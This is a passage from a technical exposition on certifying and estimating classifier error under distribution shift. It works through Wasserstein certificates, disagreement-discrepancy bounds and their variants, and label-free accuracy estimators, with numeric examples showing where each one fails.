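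Chen and Xia tested the full bound, with target labels and β = 0.2, on three tasks. The first was to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure, from 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small network on the 60 families with the lowest errors in a preliminary run and treated each of the other 120 as a target. The bounds mostly lay just above the true errors. The concept term, which an operator without labels would have missed, was large. They think this is why thousands of contestants in a public competition had failed to generalise to new families.

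The second task, ColoredMNIST, is a two-class problem with 70,000 images of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label. The third, PACS, has 9,991 pictures of objects in several styles, such as photos and sketches. For both, Chen and Xia measured the shift in the network's last internal layer, which has 128 features for ColoredMNIST and 2,048 for PACS. They therefore needed a Lipschitz constant only for the final linear layer, which is easy to compute from its weights. They calculated the bound at many points during training, and it followed the test error closely on ColoredMNIST. It was much looser on PACS but still rose and fell with the error within each run.

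In a sensitivity check on the ColoredMNIST target where the relation between colour and label is reversed, the concept term was about 1.45 and the covariate term about 0.51, so most of the measured shift was in the concept term, which unlabelled data can't reveal.

### Certificates for any shift within a given distance

The operator can also use the basic bound in advance to find how far the inputs could move before the error limit is at risk. In the running example, the source error is 6 points below the 12% limit, so the largest tolerable distance is 0.06/L. That is 0.21 with the true constant, just above the actual distance of 0.2, but 0.03 with a constant of 2. Researchers call a guarantee for every distribution within a given distance a robustness certificate.

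*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes the constant from neural-network verification software, which bounds the slope of the loss layer by layer for piecewise-linear networks and convex losses. The certificate is sound for shifts that change inputs but not their labels. If the label probabilities also vary with the input, the operator needs a bound on how much they vary.

Chu (2026) notes in *Concave Certificates* that a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space often gives too pessimistic a bound. The common alternative, which uses the loss's average slope at the data points, is accurate only for tiny shifts and isn't a true upper bound. Chu's certificate uses the largest increase in loss that moving any source case a distance t could cause. It finds the lowest concave curve that lies above this increase for every t, and the curve's height at the Wasserstein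 distance bounds the increase in average loss.

The certificate works even for 0-1 error. Suppose every correctly classified source input would have to move at least 0.1 before the classifier got it wrong. The curve then rises in a straight line to 100% at a distance of 0.1, so a shift with W = 0.02 adds at most 20 points. The worst case is that a fifth of the inputs move exactly 0.1 and the rest don't move. But the certificate depends on the correctly classified input closest to the decision boundary, so a single input very close to it makes the certificate vacuous, and a sample of 5,000 will probably contain one. The certificate does better for smoother losses. In a regression experiment on real data, a version of Chu's certificate designed for neural networks was tighter than the certificates based on a global constant or on average slopes.

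Kumar and colleagues avoid the network's constant by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. Two nearby inputs then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs, so the classifier's average accuracy on them can't differ by much. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of distance W, accuracy changes by at most erf(W / (2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. The change is at most 4 points when W is a tenth of σ and at most 10 points when W is a quarter of σ. The bound holds for any network and needs only one noisy copy of each input, but it applies to the noisy classifier, so the operator has to deploy that version and measure its source error with the noise included.

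They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by changing the colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation. They added the noise to the transformation's settings, such as the strength of the red channel, and measured distance in the same units. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with such noise, and often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network.

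These certificates assume that each new image is an altered version of an image the source could have produced, with the same label. They treat the distance between two images as infinite unless the second is an altered version of the first. An operator who compares old photographs with new photographs of different objects would therefore get an infinite distance. The operator has to estimate the size of the shift another way, such as from pictures of a test chart taken before and after a camera was replaced.

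Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, drop the smoothness assumption. Their certificates apply to any model and any bounded loss, and they report the first non-vacuous certificate on ImageNet-sized data. They measure the shift with the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of the same inputs under the two distributions. This distance is at its maximum whenever the distributions don't overlap, even if the only change is that every image is slightly darker.

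## Computing a disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg keep the deployed classifier fixed, which avoids the domain-divergence bound's search over every pair of models. They train a second model, the critic, to disagree with the classifier on the new inputs while agreeing with it on the old ones. The less the critic disagrees on the new inputs, the lower the bound.

### Replacing the true labels with a critic

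Let f be the deployed classifier and h any other model. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(f, h) = ε_T(f, h) − ε_S(f, h),

the share of target inputs on which the two models give different labels minus the same share for the source. If they disagree on 2% of old inputs and 10% of new ones, the discrepancy is 8 points. It can also be negative.

Now let y* be the function that gives every input its true label. Disagreeing with y* is the same as making a mistake, so Δ(f, y*) is the target error minus the source error, and

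ε_T(f) = ε_S(f) + Δ(f, y*).

This is true by definition and requires no assumptions about the shift. The operator can measure the source error but not Δ(f, y*), which depends on the missing labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore put a trained critic h′ in place of y*. The critic comes from a restricted class, in their case linear functions of the network's internal features or of its output scores. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one:

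Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, h′).

Then

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + Δ(f, h′),

and the operator can measure everything on the right, because counting disagreements takes only the two models' predictions.

Finding the best critic in the class is intractable, so the assumption has to hold for the critic that training finds. This is stronger than assuming that a good enough critic exists, because a badly trained critic can make the bound too low even if a better one in the same class would have given a valid bound.

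If the class contains f, the largest discrepancy is at least zero, because f's discrepancy with itself is zero. The best critic then satisfies the assumption whenever the classifier's error has not risen. But the bound also can't fall below the source error, so it can't show that a shift made the classifier more accurate.

### The theorem and its sampling term

The operator measures these quantities on samples of n_S old and n_T new cases that played no part in training the critic. If the assumption holds for h′, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

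ε_T(f) ≤ ε̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)),

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. The proof has three steps:

1. Give each old case a value of 1 if f is wrong and the critic agrees with f, −1 if f is right and the critic contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The average is the source error minus the source disagreement.
2. Give each new case a value of 1 if the critic contradicts f and 0 otherwise. The average is the target disagreement.
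3. Add the two averages and apply Hoeffding's inequality. An old case can take values from −1 to 1, twice the range of a new case. Ranges enter the inequality squared, which is where the 4 comes from.

With 5,000 labelled old cases, 5,000 unlabelled new cases and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 4.8 percentage points. Doubling the old cases would reduce it to 3.7 points, but doubling the new ones would reduce it only to 4.6.

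With 5,000 source cases and 68 target cases, the sample-size term is about 19 points, nearly all of it due to the small target sample. Some of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments had target samples this small. On such a shift, even a classifier that had lost no accuracy would get a bound about 19 points above its source error.

### Training the critic

The procedure leaves the deployed network unchanged.

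1. Run the old and new inputs through the network. Store its label for each input, along with either the features (the values in its last internal layer) or the logits (the scores it computes from those features, one per class).
2. Set aside some of the old and new inputs for evaluation.
3. On the remaining inputs, train a linear critic on the stored values. Penalise it for contradicting f on old inputs and for agreeing with f on new ones.
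4. Repeat from many random starts and with different training settings.
5. Keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on the held-out inputs, and put that discrepancy into the theorem.

Step 3 doesn't use true labels, because the critic only has to imitate f. The operator can train it on any unlabelled source inputs and save all 5,000 labelled cases for the evaluation. The new inputs, however, are needed for both training and evaluation. If half of the 5,000 new inputs go to training, the sampling term rises from 4.8 to 5.3 points.

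Choosing the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy errs on the safe side. If at least one trained critic satisfies the assumption, its discrepancy gives a valid bound, and the largest discrepancy gives a bound at least as high. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), a later variant of the method, kept the best of 30 critics for each dataset.

The two penalties have to be smooth functions, because gradient-based training can't maximise a count of disagreements directly. For agreement, Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability that the critic gives to f's label. For disagreement, they use

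ln(1 + e^u), where u is the critic's score for f's label minus its average score for the other labels.

(The paper's definition also divides this loss by ln 2.) If the critic agrees with f, then u is at least zero and the loss is at least 0.69, so the critic can bring the loss close to zero only by disagreeing.

Earlier losses lacked this property. One reversed the sign of the cross-entropy, giving ln q, which has no lower limit. In a two-class problem with two new inputs, a critic that disagrees with f on both, with score differences of −3, has an average loss of about −3. A critic with differences of −100 and +1 agrees with f on the second input, yet its average loss is about −50. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor the second critic, although it disagrees with f on only one input.

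Another loss, ln(1 + e^s / Σe^s′), compares e^s, where s is the critic's score for f's label, with the sum of e^s′ over the scores s′ of all the other labels. Suppose there are 101 classes, and the critic gives f's label a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The critic agrees with f, but the loss is only 0.03, so training does little to make it disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is 1.3 in the same situation. In their experiments, their loss found larger discrepancies on average than either of the earlier losses.

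### The running example

The table shows three possible critics. Each agrees with f on all of groups A and B and disagrees with it on some share of group C, which makes up 10% of the source data and 50% of the shifted data. The last row uses the true labels in place of a critic. The bound is the sum of the 6% source error, the discrepancy, and the sampling term of 4.8 points.

| Critic contradicts f on | Source disagreement | Target disagreement | Discrepancy | Bound |
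|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 51% |
| A fifth of C | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 19% |
| A tenth of C | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 15% |
| The true labels | 6% | 11.6% | 5.6 points | 16% |

An unrestricted critic would disagree with f on all of C, since each disagreement there adds to the discrepancy. Without the sampling term, the resulting bound is 46%, the same as the domain divergence gives when λ is zero, so holding f fixed has gained almost nothing so far. The method gives a bound below 46% only if the critic's class is too limited to disagree with f on all of C. The benchmark in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* is similar but subtracts the critic's own source error instead of its source disagreement with f.

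If the best critic in the restricted class can single out only a fifth of C, the bound drops to 19%. This bound is valid because 8 points is more than the true gap of 5.6 points.

If the critic can single out only a tenth, the assumption is false. The bound of 15% is still above the true error of 11.6%, but only because of the sampling term. With 100,000 cases on each side, that term shrinks to 1.1 points and the bound falls to 11.1%, below the true error. The operator would see no sign of this, since a critic's discrepancy of 4 points looks as plausible as one of 8.

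None of the bounds is under the 12% limit. With a source error of 6% and a true gap of 5.6 points, a bound that satisfies the assumption can be under the limit only if the sampling term is below 0.4 points, which requires about 720,000 cases on each side. A sharper inequality would help, because the theorem's margin allows for much more variance than there is here. For the critic that rejects a fifth of C, Bernstein's inequality with the true variances gives a margin of about 1.8 points and a bound of about 16%.

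### How much the assumption does

Subtracting the source error from both sides of the bound gives back the assumption. As Rosenfeld and Garg point out, the two are the same statement apart from sampling. The theorem accounts for random variation in the samples but gives no independent reason to think the target error is low, so citing it won't answer someone who doubts the bound.

The equivalence is useful once labels arrive. Suppose the operator later gets labels for all the held-out new cases. If the assumption was false, the measured target error will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be higher than

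ε̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h′) − √(2(n_S + n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (n_S · n_T)).

A measured error at or below this value is therefore strong evidence that the assumption was true. With 5,000 cases on each side and δ = 0.000001, the last term is 10.5 points. The threshold is 35.5% for the critic that rejects all of C and 3.5% for the critic that rejects a fifth of C, so a measured error of about 11.6% would confirm the assumption for the first critic but be inconclusive for the second. Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm the assumption this way for about half of their larger test shifts using features and a quarter using logits.

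Once the shifted data has labels, the operator can measure the error and no longer needs the bound. Checking the method against those labels shows how it has done on past shifts, but the operator still has to justify using it on the next one.

### The case for simple critics

Rosenfeld and Garg mainly argue that the true labels were not chosen to make f look bad, whereas the critic is trained to do exactly that. If the true labels were the worst case for f on the new data, its accuracy there would be 0%, which they say doesn't happen in practice. So a fairly simple function chosen to contradict f should be able to reach at least as large a disagreement discrepancy with f as the true labels do.

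The critic doesn't need to resemble the true labeling function. In the running example, even if f's mistakes in group C were scattered in a pattern no linear function could reproduce, a linear critic that disagreed with f on a completely different 14% of C would still have a discrepancy of 5.6 points, which is enough for the bound.

Earlier work also found that linear functions of a network's existing features were accurate under shift. If some linear function closely matches the true labels on both old and new data, the best linear critic's discrepancy must be nearly as large as the true one, or larger. The operator can therefore examine whether the features are likely to contain the information needed to label the new cases correctly.

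A small example shows how much the restriction to linear functions can matter. Suppose each input has two features, with old cases at (−1, 0), labeled 0, and at (1, 0), labeled 1. New cases are split equally between (−1, 5) and (1, 5). A domain classifier separates old from new perfectly, so the domain-divergence bound is vacuous.

First, suppose f predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. A linear critic that agrees with f on the old cases can tilt its boundary to contradict f at one of the two new points, but not at both, so the largest discrepancy it can reach is 50 points. For a two-class problem, that is no better than guessing. A more flexible critic would reach 100 points.

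Now let f predict 1 whenever the sum of the two features is positive. It gets every old case right and labels both new points 1. A critic that predicts 1 when the first feature exceeds the second also gets every old case right, but it labels both new points 0. The discrepancy is 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. The data are the same as for the previous classifier, but only this f depends on a feature that never varied in the source. Rosenfeld and Garg draw a similar pair of examples.

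In the two-worlds example, a critic that can contradict f on every image from the new scanner gives a bound of 45% before the sampling term, the same as the domain divergence. If the critic can contradict f on only a quarter of those images, the bound is 15%. This lower bound excludes the reversed world, where the error is 41%, because the operator has assumed that the true labels are no worse for f than a linear function's would be.

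The bound does not account for concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the mailbox owner starts to count newsletters as spam, every critic still has a discrepancy of about zero. Suppose newsletters are 10% of the mail and the filter lets them all through. Its error rises from 6% to 16%, but with 5,000 old and 5,000 new messages the bound is 10.8%. Mishra and Liu derive a version that adds the joint error λ to cover such changes. Computing λ requires target labels, so they drop it and follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming that the same labelling rule applies to old and new data.

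### Features, logits or principal components

The critic's class depends on which of the network's internal values the critic takes as input. A smaller class lowers the upper bound on error but requires a stronger assumption.

In a ten-class network with 512 features, a linear critic on the features has 5,130 parameters, while one on the ten logits has 110. The logits are linear functions of the features, so any linear critic on the logits is equivalent to one on the features. The largest discrepancy over logit critics is therefore no higher than the largest over feature critics.

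Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the logits usually lose little information, because trained networks tend to concentrate it in about as many directions as there are classes. In their tests, bounds computed from features were always valid but very loose, and bounds computed from logits were much tighter and nearly always valid for networks trained in ordinary ways. They use logits by default.

Training the critic on logits seems reasonable as a default but risky as a rule. A classifier's logits keep the information it uses to tell its classes apart. If a new kind of customer differs from the old ones in a way the last layer ignores, a critic on the logits can't pick out those customers, though a critic on the features might. In the earlier example, half of the new group C had foreign documents, and the target error was 17.6%. The true gap is then 11.6 points, and a critic that can reject only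 a fifth of C falls well short of it.

A third option is to keep only the features' top principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Rosenfeld and Garg tried keeping all the components, then a quarter, and so on down to 1/128. The bounds fell steadily, but many were invalid when few components were kept, apparently because a critic sometimes needs directions with less variance.

They noticed that training behaved differently when they had cut too much. With all the features, the critic quickly learned to agree with f on the old inputs. With very few components, its agreement rose slowly and unevenly. They turned this into a validity score. Let a_1, a_2, … be the critic's agreement with f on the source after each pass through the training data, and let m be the pass with the highest agreement. Then

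score = a_m / (a_1 + |a_2 − a_1| + … + |a_m − a_(m−1)|).

If agreement goes from 90% to 97% to 99%, the score is 0.99 / (0.90 + 0.07 + 0.02) = 1. If it goes from 60% up to 85%, down to 70%, and then up to 90%, the score is 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.75.

In the tests, the score was roughly proportional to how far the bound lay above the true error. An operator can compute the bound with fewer and fewer components and discard any result whose score is below some threshold. The remaining bounds are closer to the true error, but more of them fall below it.

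The score needs no target labels, but it only measures how easily the critic trained. It can show that a critic class is too small to imitate f, but not the more important failure, where the true labeling function has a larger disagreement discrepancy than any critic in the class. Rosenfeld and Garg say the score was the first formula they tried and could probably be much better. A value selected with it is best treated as an estimate.

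### Training that hides the shift from the critic

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted before they ran the tests that the bound could fail for domain-adversarial methods. These methods make source and target features look alike to a domain classifier, which also takes away the critic's means of finding disagreement.

The operator can turn any critic into a domain classifier by guessing "new" wherever the critic disagrees with f and "old" everywhere else. If the critic's discrepancy is Δ, this classifier's accuracy on equal numbers of old and new inputs is (1 + Δ)/2. For example, the critic that disagrees with f on all of group C has a discrepancy of 40 points, which gives 70% accuracy. If adversarial training has held every such domain classifier to at most 52% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 4 points. The bound then drops to at most the source error plus 4 points plus the sampling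 term, regardless of the true error.

In the extreme case, an example from Zhao and colleagues, the source and target features match perfectly but the labels are opposite. Every critic on those features has a discrepancy of zero, so with 5,000 cases from each of source and target, a classifier with a 6% source error and a 94% target error would get a bound of 10.8%.

In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, bounds computed from logits failed much more often for networks trained with a penalty on domain differences, though they underestimated the error by less than competing estimates did. Bounds computed from features were valid even for these networks. Adaptation methods that use unlabelled target data without this penalty did not cause the same problem.

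A network's training history is therefore part of the evidence for the assumption. The same reasoning suggests caution about optimising for the bound. If an operator retrains a classifier many times and keeps the version with the lowest bound, the selection favours versions whose features hide the shift, as well as versions that are more accurate. Hostile inputs are a related problem, because an attacker chooses them to make f look better than it is. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, altered up to half of the target data to widen the gap between the true error and the bound, and concluded that the method's assumption may not always hold in practice.

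### Why the earlier losses miss some disagreement

Marchant and colleagues also prove that Rosenfeld and Garg's pair of training losses is not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes. A loss is Bayes consistent if, given unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, the discrepancy approaches its largest possible value whenever the loss approaches its minimum.

The proof considers one input at a time. Let r be the input's frequency in the source divided by its frequency in the target, the inverse of its importance weight. An unrestricted critic maximizes the discrepancy by disagreeing with f wherever r is below 1 and agreeing wherever r is above 1.

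Now suppose the critic gives all K classes the same score on this input, and consider a small increase in its score for f's label. The agreement loss falls at the rate r(K − 1)/K, and the disagreement loss, without the constant factor, rises at the rate 1/2. The critic therefore settles on agreement whenever

r > K / (2K − 2).

With two classes the threshold is 1, the correct value. With ten classes it is 0.56, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of classes grows. For inputs with r between the threshold and 1, the trained critic agrees with f where it should disagree.

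Group C in the running example has r = 0.2, so an unrestricted critic would still reject it. A milder shift can go undetected. Suppose there are ten classes and one region of inputs grows from 40% of cases to 60%, so r is 0.67 there. The largest possible discrepancy is 20 points, but the critic that minimises the old losses agrees with f everywhere, so its discrepancy is zero. With a source error of 6% and the usual sampling term, the bound is 10.8%, instead of the 30.8% that the largest discrepancy would give.

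This doesn't prove that the true labels have a larger discrepancy with f than such a critic does, so the lower value of the bound may still be correct. But it is low because the loss is inconsistent, and the operator trusted it because training was supposed to search thoroughly for disagreement. Marchant and colleagues prove the same inconsistency for the loss in a learned shift detector, which raises an alarm when a critic disagrees with f unusually often on new inputs.

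Their replacement for the disagreement loss is

−ln(1 − q),

where q is again the critic's probability for f's label. It mirrors the agreement loss −ln q. The best q for an input is r/(1 + r), which is above one half exactly when r is above 1. Marchant and colleagues conclude that the new pair of losses is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

The argument is sound for two classes, where the old and new losses coincide. It has a gap for more than two, because a critic can put less than half of its probability on f's label and still rank that label first. In the ten-class example with r = 0.67, the new loss is minimised when the critic puts q = 40% on f's label, however it divides the other 60%. If it spreads the 60% evenly over the other nine classes, each gets 6.7%, so the critic still predicts f's label and has a discrepancy of zero despite minimising the loss. Marchant and colleagues'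 proof assumes that agreeing with f requires a probability above one half, which is true only for two classes.

The operator can close the gap by changing how the critic's output is converted to a label. Whenever the critic gives f's label a probability below 50%, it predicts the most likely of the other labels. An unrestricted critic that minimises the new loss then disagrees with f exactly where r is below 1. The theorem applies to any critic, including this one, although this critic is no longer a linear function of the features.

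Even without this change, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost four out of five comparisons on image data. However, the proofs concern unrestricted critics, and no result yet guarantees that either loss finds the best linear critic. The operator can train critics with both losses and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data, since a larger discrepancy makes the assumption weaker.

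### The overlap-aware variant

Mishra and Liu also consider the region where source and target inputs overlap, but they are concerned that the critic disagrees with f too much there. On an input that is common in both samples, one loss pushes the critic to agree with f and the other pushes it to disagree. In simulations with 4,000 two-dimensional datasets, critics trained in the original way began to contradict f even on source data as the overlap grew, which made the bounds looser than necessary.

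Their remedy is to count disagreement only outside the overlap, which they define as the set of inputs whose density is above some level α in both source and target. Splitting the true gap into a part inside the overlap and a part outside gives

ε_T(f) = ε_S(f) + Δ_outside(f, y*) + Δ_inside(f, y*).

They then make two assumptions. Outside the overlap, the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one, as before. Inside the overlap, f's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source, so Δ_inside(f, y*) is at most zero. The bound becomes

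ε_T(f) ≤ ε̂_S(f) + Δ̂_outside(f, h′)

plus the same sampling term.

The argument for the second assumption is that f learned from plenty of data in the overlap, so it should predict about as well there on new cases as on old ones. But the assumption concerns the total share of mistakes, which can change even if the error rate on each kind of input doesn't, because it also depends on how common each kind of input is.

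In the running example, let α be the share of cases that a group must exceed in both samples to belong to the overlap. With α = 5%, all three groups belong to the overlap and nothing is left outside it, so the discrepancy is zero and the bound is 10.8%. This is below the true error of 11.6%, even though the error rate in every group is the same as before. The assumption fails because f's mistakes in C grew from 1.8% of all cases to 9%.

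With α = 15%, group C falls outside the overlap because it made up only 10% of the source. The second assumption then holds for A and B, but an unrestricted critic rejects all of C and the bound returns to 51%. Depending on α, the bound is therefore either too low or useless. Mishra and Liu note that choosing α ideally requires a held-out set to check the second assumption.

In practice, they train a domain classifier on the features or logits instead of choosing α. They multiply each new input's disagreement loss by the classifier's estimated probability that the input is new, so new inputs that resemble typical source inputs count for little, and those unlike anything in the source count almost fully. They leave the agreement loss on source inputs at full weight, because discounting both losses would give the critic no training signal favoring agreement or disagreement where the two distributions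 overlap.

Suppose the critic is unrestricted and the domain classifier is exact. An input r times as common in the target as in the source gets the weight 1/(1 + r), so the two losses balance as if the ratio were r(1 + r). With two classes, the critic then contradicts f only on inputs more than 1.6 times as common in the target. With ten classes and the original losses, the factor is 2.5. The critic would still contradict f on Group C, which is five times as common in the target, but not on a region that grew from 40% of cases to 60%, which is only 1.5 times as common.

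Marchant and colleagues treat agreement on such inputs as an error in the optimisation, whereas Mishra and Liu seek it deliberately. Which approach is right depends on whether f does worse than average on the inputs that became moderately more common. If it does, its error has risen and the overlap-aware critic will tend to miss the rise. If it doesn't, the original critic makes the bound higher than necessary.

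The variant also depends on the domain classifier. If the classifier misses a real difference between old and new inputs, they appear to overlap, which lowers the bound. Mishra and Liu suspect this is why some of their bounds were slightly too low. The same problem is an obvious danger with domain-adversarial features. In their tests, the overlap-aware bounds were usually tighter than the original bounds but valid somewhat less often.

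## Reading accuracy estimates that carry no guarantee

Many tools predict the target error instead of bounding it, mostly from the classifier's outputs. They take little compute and often come within a few percentage points of the true error. But each relies on an unstated assumption about the target data, and the estimate usually looks just as plausible when that assumption is false.

### Average confidence

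A neural-network classifier usually turns its scores into one probability per class, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on the target inputs, so an average of 93% gives an estimated error of 7%.

Average confidence is a correct estimate of accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning that it gets 90% of cases right when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other confidence levels. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled source cases.

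Calibration on the source doesn't carry over to the target, even when only the mix of groups changes. Suppose that 80% of the source cases with 90% confidence come from group A, where the classifier gets 95% of them right, and 20% come from group C, where it gets 70% right. It then gets 90% of these cases right, so it is calibrated at that confidence. If the shares are reversed in the target, it gets only 75% right at the same confidence.

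In 2022, Garg and colleagues measured how much temperature scaling improved accuracy estimates. On natural shifts of ImageNet, it cut the average gap between estimated and true accuracy from 18.1 to 6.0 points. On a 30-class BREEDS task whose target data contained new subgroups, the gap was still 26.3 points after scaling, down from 44.0.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, corrected for overconfidence by using only the change in confidence:

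estimated target error = source error + average source confidence − average target confidence.

Adding the drop in average confidence to the source error gives an estimate of the error on the shifted data. If the source error is 6% and average confidence falls from 97% to 93%, the estimate is 10%. This assumes that accuracy falls by exactly as much as average confidence. If temperature scaling has made average confidence equal to accuracy on the source data, the estimate is one minus the average confidence on the shifted data.

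They tested this on 12 kinds of ImageNet classifier and six natural shifts. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave a mean estimation error of 23 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for average confidence and 7.2 for the formula. A regression trained on labelled synthetic shifts to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence had a mean error of 5.0 points. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected to make classifiers fail, accuracy fell by 87 points on average and the regression's estimate was off by 38.9.

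A regression of this kind also needs labelled data from shifts that resemble the next one. When Garg and colleagues fitted it on shifts with familiar subgroups and applied it to new subgroups, its estimates were still off by 13.3 points.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, counts the low-confidence cases instead of averaging. It has two steps:

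1. On the labelled source cases, find the threshold t such that the share of cases with confidence below t equals the source error.
2. Report the share of target cases with confidence below t as the target error.

In the running example, the classifier makes 300 mistakes on 5,000 source cases. The operator sorts those cases by confidence and sets the threshold t just above the 300th lowest confidence, say at 71%. Suppose the 300 cases below t come from the three groups as follows, and the cases inside each group don't change.

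| Group | Source cases | Source mistakes | Source cases below t | Target cases | Target cases below t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 120 | 150 | 1,000 | 50 |
| B | 1,500 | 90 | 90 | 1,500 | 90 |
| C | 500 | 90 | 60 | 2,500 | 300 |
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 300 | 5,000 | 440 |

The estimate is 440 / 5,000 = 8.8%, but the group error rates imply 11.6%. The classifier is a little too confident in C, which has little effect while C is a tenth of the cases.

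The cases below t don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. The method needs only that two kinds of exception cancel out:

estimated error − true error = Pr_T[confidence below t, but right] − Pr_T[confidence at least t, but wrong].

We chose t in step 1 so that the two terms are equal on the source, and we assume they stay equal on the target.

The accuracy estimates were often roughly right in the 2022 tests. With temperature scaling and a score based on the spread of all the class probabilities, they were off by an average of 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points on the ImageNet and CIFAR shifts. On the BREEDS shifts, which introduced new subgroups, the average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points, still lower than for the other methods.

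### Confidence Optimal Transport

A classifier that has gone wrong often predicts some classes too frequently. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, use this sign, assuming that classes are as common in the target as in the source. They take the classifier's vector of class probabilities for each target case, draw the same number of labels in the source proportions, and pair vectors with labels so that the average gap is as small as possible. The gap for a pair is the largest difference between an entry of the vector and the matching entry of a vector with 100% on that label. The average gap is the estimated error.

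Suppose half the source patients are sick. On the target data, the classifier calls 80% of patients healthy and 20% sick, always with 90% confidence, so average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. But if half the target patients are also sick, at least 30% of the predictions must be wrong. The pairing has to match 30% of the patients, all predicted healthy, to "sick" labels, and each of these counts as 0.9 of an error. The other 70% count as 0.1 each, so the estimated error is 27% + 7% = 34%.

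Average confidence is the same calculation with each vector paired to its own predicted label, so the transport estimate of error can never be lower than the average-confidence estimate. The transport estimate is wrong when the class shares change. If only 20% of the new patients are sick, the classifier's true error may match the average-confidence estimate, in which case 34% is too high.

Lu and colleagues found that a version of the transport method with a threshold on the transport costs was off by 10.5 points on the hardest BREEDS task, while thresholded confidence was off by 16.6. On some shifts in that task, thresholded confidence predicted an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%. The transport method did worse than plain average confidence on CivilComments, a set of online comments whose class shares shift. It was off by 4.7 points, and average confidence was off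 by 1.5.

### Agreement between models

Other estimates compare several models. The simplest is how often the classifier disagrees on the target data with a second copy trained using a different random seed.

The rate at which two copies of a classifier disagree matches their error rate if the votes of many such copies are calibrated. Suppose 90% of copies label an image "dog" and 10% label it "cat", and that such images are in fact dogs 90% of the time. A random copy is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and two random copies disagree with the same probability. As with confidence, the votes have to be calibrated on the target data, where nobody can check this without labels.

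Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, dropped the calibration requirement. Earlier work had found that if one plots many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. (The axes use a probit scale, which replaces each share by the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.) Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often lies on nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Their procedure is:

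1. Run a collection of networks on the source and target inputs.
2. For each pair, compute the share of inputs on which the two predict the same label, separately for source and target.
3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Apply the line to the deployed classifier's source accuracy.

For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A classifier with 94% source accuracy is at 1.555 on the probit scale, so the line predicts 0.870 × 1.555 − 0.239 = 1.114 on the target, or 86.7% accuracy. The line through the true accuracies gives 85.7%.

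A refined version, which also uses the deployed model's own agreement with the others, was off by 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven shifts where the linear relationship held and by 3.9 on an eighth. The operator doesn't need to train dozens of networks, because checkpoints saved during one training run also worked, though slightly less well. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement and accuracy lines didn't match.

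An operator using this method can also see when agreement fits a line poorly, which warns that the accuracy estimate may be unreliable. On tumour images from different hospitals and on wildlife photographs, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, and the estimates were off by about 5 points.

### A feature that reverses

All of these methods can be badly wrong at once, with no warning. Suppose the old hospital took X-rays of very ill patients with a portable machine, which prints a marker on the image. Half the images had the marker. Of those, 94% showed sick patients, while 94% of the unmarked images showed healthy patients. The classifier relies only on the marker, so its source error is 6%. Its confidence varies slightly with the sharpness of the print and averages 94%.

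The new hospital uses the portable machine for routine screening. As before, half its images have the marker and half its patients are sick. But now 94% of marked images show healthy patients and 94% of unmarked ones show sick patients, so the classifier's true error is 94%.

| Estimator | Hidden assumption | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy on the target | 6% |
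| Difference of confidences | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence | 6% |
| Average thresholded confidence | The two kinds of exception still cancel out | 6% |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | Class shares are unchanged, and other mistakes lower the confidence | 6% |
| Disagreement of two copies | The copies' votes are calibrated on the target | 0% |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy follows the agreement line | 6% |

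The classifier's outputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, so no calculation on them can detect the change. Class shares are unchanged too, so the transport method fails even though its stated assumption is true. Two copies that both read the marker never disagree. If the operator's other networks vary in how reliably they read the marker, every pair still agrees exactly as often at the new hospital as at the old one. The agreement points then lie exactly on a line that predicts no loss of accuracy, so the warning sign does not appear.

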